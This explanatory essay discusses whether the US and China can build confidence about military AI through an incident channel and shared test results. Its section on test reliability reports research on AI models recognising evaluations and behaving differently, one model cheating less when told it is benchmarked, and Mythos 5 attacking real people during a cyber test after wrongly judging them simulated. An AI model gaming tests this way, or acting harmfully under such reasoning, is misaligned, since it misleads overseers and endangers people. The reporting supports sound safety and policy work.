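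The White House announced on 25 September that the United States and China would set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) at IST wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two presidents' summit that week had ended without a formal AI agreement. Both accounts can be true if the presidents agreed in principle and left the terms for later.

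On November 10, Bessent said the channel would carry rapid warnings about serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Two days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as still in development and reported that the governments also planned to exchange best practices for testing advanced models.

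This is much closer to a CBM between states than the public databases of 2023, which mostly collected journalists' investigations. It combines the hotline and incident sharing, though a channel for serious incidents alone would leave out the near misses that make reporting so useful in aviation. The two governments will also have to decide what counts as an incident, which the workshop left open. Each can warn the other only about what it knows, so the channel will depend on companies telling their own governments quickly when a model goes wrong.

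AI companies still publish system cards with major new models, and foreign governments can read them. But a card for a commercial product does not describe a version that a military has adapted, and a rival government has few ways to check the card's claims. The planned exchange on testing could do more to build confidence between the two governments, provided each learns enough about the other's methods to judge the results.

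## The 2024 case for sharing AI test results between states

In March 2024 Walker and three co-authors made a fuller case for two methods from the 2023 workshop, red teaming and evaluations. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) proposed that states exchange the results of such tests on military AI, much as the Cold War powers exchanged data about their missiles. Two of the four authors, Shoker and Alan Hickey, worked at OpenAI, which would have a role in the scheme.

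Lawfare published the article on 18 March, a day before the first meeting of the states that had signed the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. The non-binding declaration, which the United States launched in February 2023, commits them to using military AI lawfully and within a responsible human chain of command. Shoker and colleagues wanted these states to exchange test results.

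### Why states would need test results

The argument starts from the fact that foundation models are general-purpose. One model can summarise intelligence reports, and developers can adapt it to label satellite images, choose targets or support nuclear command and control. A rival that discovers a country has such a model therefore learns little about how the country plans to use it. This also makes it easier for the country to lie about any wrongdoing it plans.

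The effect of AI on escalation is also unclear. A state might treat an attack by an autonomous weapon as more serious than the same attack by a piloted drone, and retaliate harder. But an attacker might also use AI to stay just below the level that would make its enemy escalate, while making the war longer and more destructive. Shoker and colleagues saw signs of this in Ukraine, where reported uses of autonomous weapons did not seem to provoke more retaliation than remotely piloted drones did. They acknowledged that the comparison is difficult because there is no agreed definition of "autonomous", and suggested working on one as an early confidence-building measure.

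Models also spread easily, so more people can misuse them. Export controls on chips can slow the spread but not stop it, and by 2024 some image generators already ran on phones.

Shoker and colleagues conclude from this that states need evidence about each other's models, because otherwise each can bluff about what its systems can do. They cite the exchange of missile launch data as a precedent. After invading Ukraine, Russia kept sharing launch data through the risk reduction centres it had set up with the United States for that purpose, and American officials could point to this as a reassuring sign.

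A launch notice is easier to check than a test result, though. American satellites can detect a launch, so the United States would soon discover a missing or false notice. A government can't check a rival's test score without access to the model.

### How the two methods work

Red teaming often takes place within a simulated attack. Traditional cybersecurity red teams look mainly for technical weaknesses, but those testing a language model look for abilities with social, political or economic effects. Developers use the findings to add protections, such as a classifier that blocks harmful requests.

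Evaluations measure what a model can do and how safely it behaves. They include multiple-choice questions, puzzles, simulations and experiments that compare two versions of a system. A red team might discover, for example, that a model invents details when satellite images are blurred, and an evaluation could then measure how often this happens. Repeating the evaluation after each update would show a military whether the fault was getting worse.

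The exchange could grow in stages. The Declaration's signatories would first share red-team findings and evaluation results. Governments could also hold private joint exercises where foreign officials watch the model respond, which would partly solve the problem of verification. If governments came to trust each other enough, they could also share the prompts.

National AI safety institutes would be the model, although in 2024 they had little capacity for this. Shoker and colleagues thought the $10 million then proposed for the American institute was far too little, and noted that Britain had given its own £100 million. Even the British institute limited its work on misuse to threats from non-state actors. Shoker and colleagues were therefore proposing a military use for skills that governments were only beginning to acquire for civilian purposes.

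### Malfunctions and secrets

Shoker and colleagues claim that disclosing a flaw in advance makes a later plea of malfunction more credible. The system card for the stray drone warned of errors in bad weather, which would make the plea more credible for a crossing in those conditions, but not for one on a clear day.

A government that wanted an excuse could still wait for bad weather. An enemy would also learn from the disclosed results when the system is least reliable, a risk the article does not discuss.

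They also claim that states can share results without revealing how they built a model, because testers see only the model's responses to their prompts. Several AI companies let the public probe their models this way at the DefCon hacker convention in 2023. Later practice supports the claim for commercial models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 advanced systems and published the main trends in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

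For a weapon, however, performance may be more sensitive than design. A state has reason to hide how well a system finds submarines, even if the result reveals nothing about the system's architecture. Companies also withhold information, and Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) with redactions. States would probably find it easiest to share results on safety and reliability in general tasks, but those results reveal the least about a particular weapon.

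### How far tests predict behaviour

Shoker and colleagues acknowledge that tests offer only a partial view of a model. The largest models have trillions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and people cannot ask enough questions to discover everything such a model can do. The article does not address the possibility that a model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it, a problem that has become prominent since.

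In December 2026 AISI published findings from its pre-release tests of new models. In one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. A model can consider this without acting on it, so the figure alone doesn't show that the results were misleading. Evaluators can sometimes spot this by reading a model's written reasoning, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

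In audits of the same model, Anthropic checked whether awareness of being tested affected its choices. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge then scored each transcript. In 43% of transcripts, the score indicated that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, up from 32% for the earlier Opus 5. Anthropic said little about how much the behaviour changed or in which direction, as cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

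A small experiment on the related Claude Fable 5.2 would give a rival who knew of it good reason to distrust a clean test report. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line only reduced the previous version's rate from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

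Chinese models have the same problem. The research group Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could tell when they were being tested (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. Neither side could therefore take the other's good results at face value.

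The best evidence in favour of testing comes from a comparison of safety tests with real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how AI agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations, so the tests understated their safety. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed the results substantially. This may explain the drop that peralice saw, because the added line described what the benchmark measured.

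Bad test results can also be informative when a model thinks its situation is simulated. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

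This supports the article's claim about malfunctions more than the rest of its argument. A state that blames a malfunction relies on failures that testers have already found, and those remain good evidence. But if the model may have recognised that it was being tested, an absence of failures is much weaker evidence for reassuring a rival that the system is safe.

A test of the model alone can also miss faults elsewhere in a military system. In the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab's podcast on the Pentagon, Shoker described an American missile strike that hit a girls' school and killed about 175 people, mostly children. She cited a *New York Times* investigation that traced the strike to an outdated database. Reddie added that failures can occur at every point where an officer, a language model and targeting data interact. States would need to test the whole system to find such faults, and sharing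 the results would reveal more about their operations.

AI companies already supplement tests with other evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring models during training and use, and auditing them by trying to provoke bad behaviour. Militaries could do the same, but they would be reluctant to give a rival records of a model's use in war.

### Whether rivals will take part

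Rivals might be expected to take part because voluntary measures require little of them. The measures don't need a legislature's approval, and a state can withdraw to protest against a competitor's behaviour. The Russian launch notices show that such an exchange can continue during a war in which the two sides support opposing armies.

Shoker and colleagues gave this example almost two years before New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. The launch-data agreement dates from the Cold War and the treaty only from 2010, so the notices did not have to end with the treaty, but the example can't show whether Russia has continued to send them.

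They also recognise, as the 2023 proceedings did for a hotline, that states will join only if they see the risks the same way. Shared test results are supposed to create that common view, but states may need it before they agree to share anything. Starting with the Declaration's signatories was a sensible response to this problem, since they had at least accepted the same principles.

Vergun (2023), in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, counted 47 signatory states by November 2023. The Blaze's *U.S. to hold a meeting with dozens of allies* later gave the number as 53, without China or Russia, the main rivals of the United States. In the same report, Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, objected that the countries with the most worrying military uses of AI were absent.

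In 2024 the obstacle for the American-sponsored Declaration was persuading America's rivals to join. Its signatories had held a plenary meeting and set up working groups, but the process stopped in 2025 after the change of American administration, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. In October 2025 the United States voted against a UN resolution on responsible military AI that it had previously supported, arguing that the resolution could lead to centralised global control over the technology and American forces. By 2026 the United States had left the Declaration idle.

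A separate series of summits on military AI has also lost support. Horowitz and Kahn report in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that about 60 countries endorsed the outcome of each of the first two summits, but only 35 did so in Spain in February 2026. The United States and China were not among the 35. China had also refused to endorse the 2024 text, mainly because of its wording on human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that the Chinese delegation in Spain promoted "human-centered military artificial intelligence", so China accepts some of the language of restraint even though it did not endorse the document.

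Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) describes governments as facing a "prisoner's dilemma". All might be safer with common limits, but each fears falling behind if it accepts limits and others don't. Sharing test results is a milder step than limiting weapons, but a state may also fear falling behind if it alone discloses its weaknesses.

The UN talks on autonomous weapons have made more progress. On 21 November 2026 governments agreed in Geneva to start developing international rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has resisted binding rules. The text could include the common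 definition of autonomy that the Lawfare article called for, but the rules might not cover software that only recommends targets to an officer.

China and the United States are closer to exchanging information directly. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to begin government talks on AI, and the White House has since announced the dialogue and incident channel described earlier. The two governments also plan to exchange testing practices. This is the nearest they have come to the 2024 proposal, but they can compare methods without sharing how their models performed.

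Governments have shared more with their allies. Britain's AISI said it agreed in May 2026 to exchange research findings with its Australian counterpart, and that a joint statement with Germany on AI safety followed in June. States can also learn about some foreign models without any agreement. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's overall abilities similar to those of an American model released about six months earlier. With independent testing, a state doesn't have to trust a rival's figures, but it can't test models that a military keeps secret.

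Horowitz and Kahn want middle powers such as the Netherlands and South Korea to continue without waiting for the United States or China, and to take over some of the Declaration's work on helping states use military AI safely. This fits another aim of the Lawfare article, to help countries without large military research programmes understand the systems that will affect them. Their proposal would do little to reassure the United States and China about each other.

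### Whether companies can be parties

Cold War confidence-building measures were agreements between governments. Shoker and colleagues also want a role for academics, civil society and AI companies, which had a role in the 2023 proposals too. Others have taken up the idea. UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* (2026) offers companies voluntary guidelines. In September 2026, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute held a closed meeting on how states and companies can cooperate on lawful military AI (SIPRI, 2026).

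The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how little a company may be able to promise. Shoker traced it to a memorandum of 9 January 2026 in which the Pentagon demanded that suppliers accept all lawful uses. OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to the Pentagon's wording, though OpenAI also announced the same two limits as Anthropic, on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Only Anthropic was labelled a supply-chain risk, a term that Reddie noted had usually been applied to foreign companies such as Huawei.

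The government could also change suppliers. In the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab discussion, Reddie believed Anthropic's model was the only one approved for classified work, but Shoker found that OpenAI had just reached a deal for classified networks. She also said the State Department had told its staff to use GPT-4.1, an older model with weaker safeguards. A rival state that had studied the test results for one model might therefore face a different one a few weeks later, and the first model's developer could not prevent the change.

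The courts have not settled how far a company can resist. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. That is a serious problem for any measure that relies on companies, because a developer can't guarantee how a military will use its model if it can't influence the model once the military has it.

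There is still a case for including AI companies. Microsoft and researchers from rival companies, including OpenAI, filed court briefs supporting Anthropic, so firms may be better able to defend a common standard together than alone. Shoker also supported the lawsuit, though she considered Anthropic's two limits inadequate. Reddie thought the Pentagon could have renegotiated or left the contract, which suggests that a government and its supplier could instead agree on testing and disclosure before the model enters service.

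Such a contract could reassure a rival only if its terms were public. Reddie doubted that any outsiders had seen Anthropic's original agreement, and Shoker could not establish exactly what Anthropic's model had done in American targeting. Companies can share test results and explain a model's known faults, but only the government using the model can tell a rival what it uses the model for.
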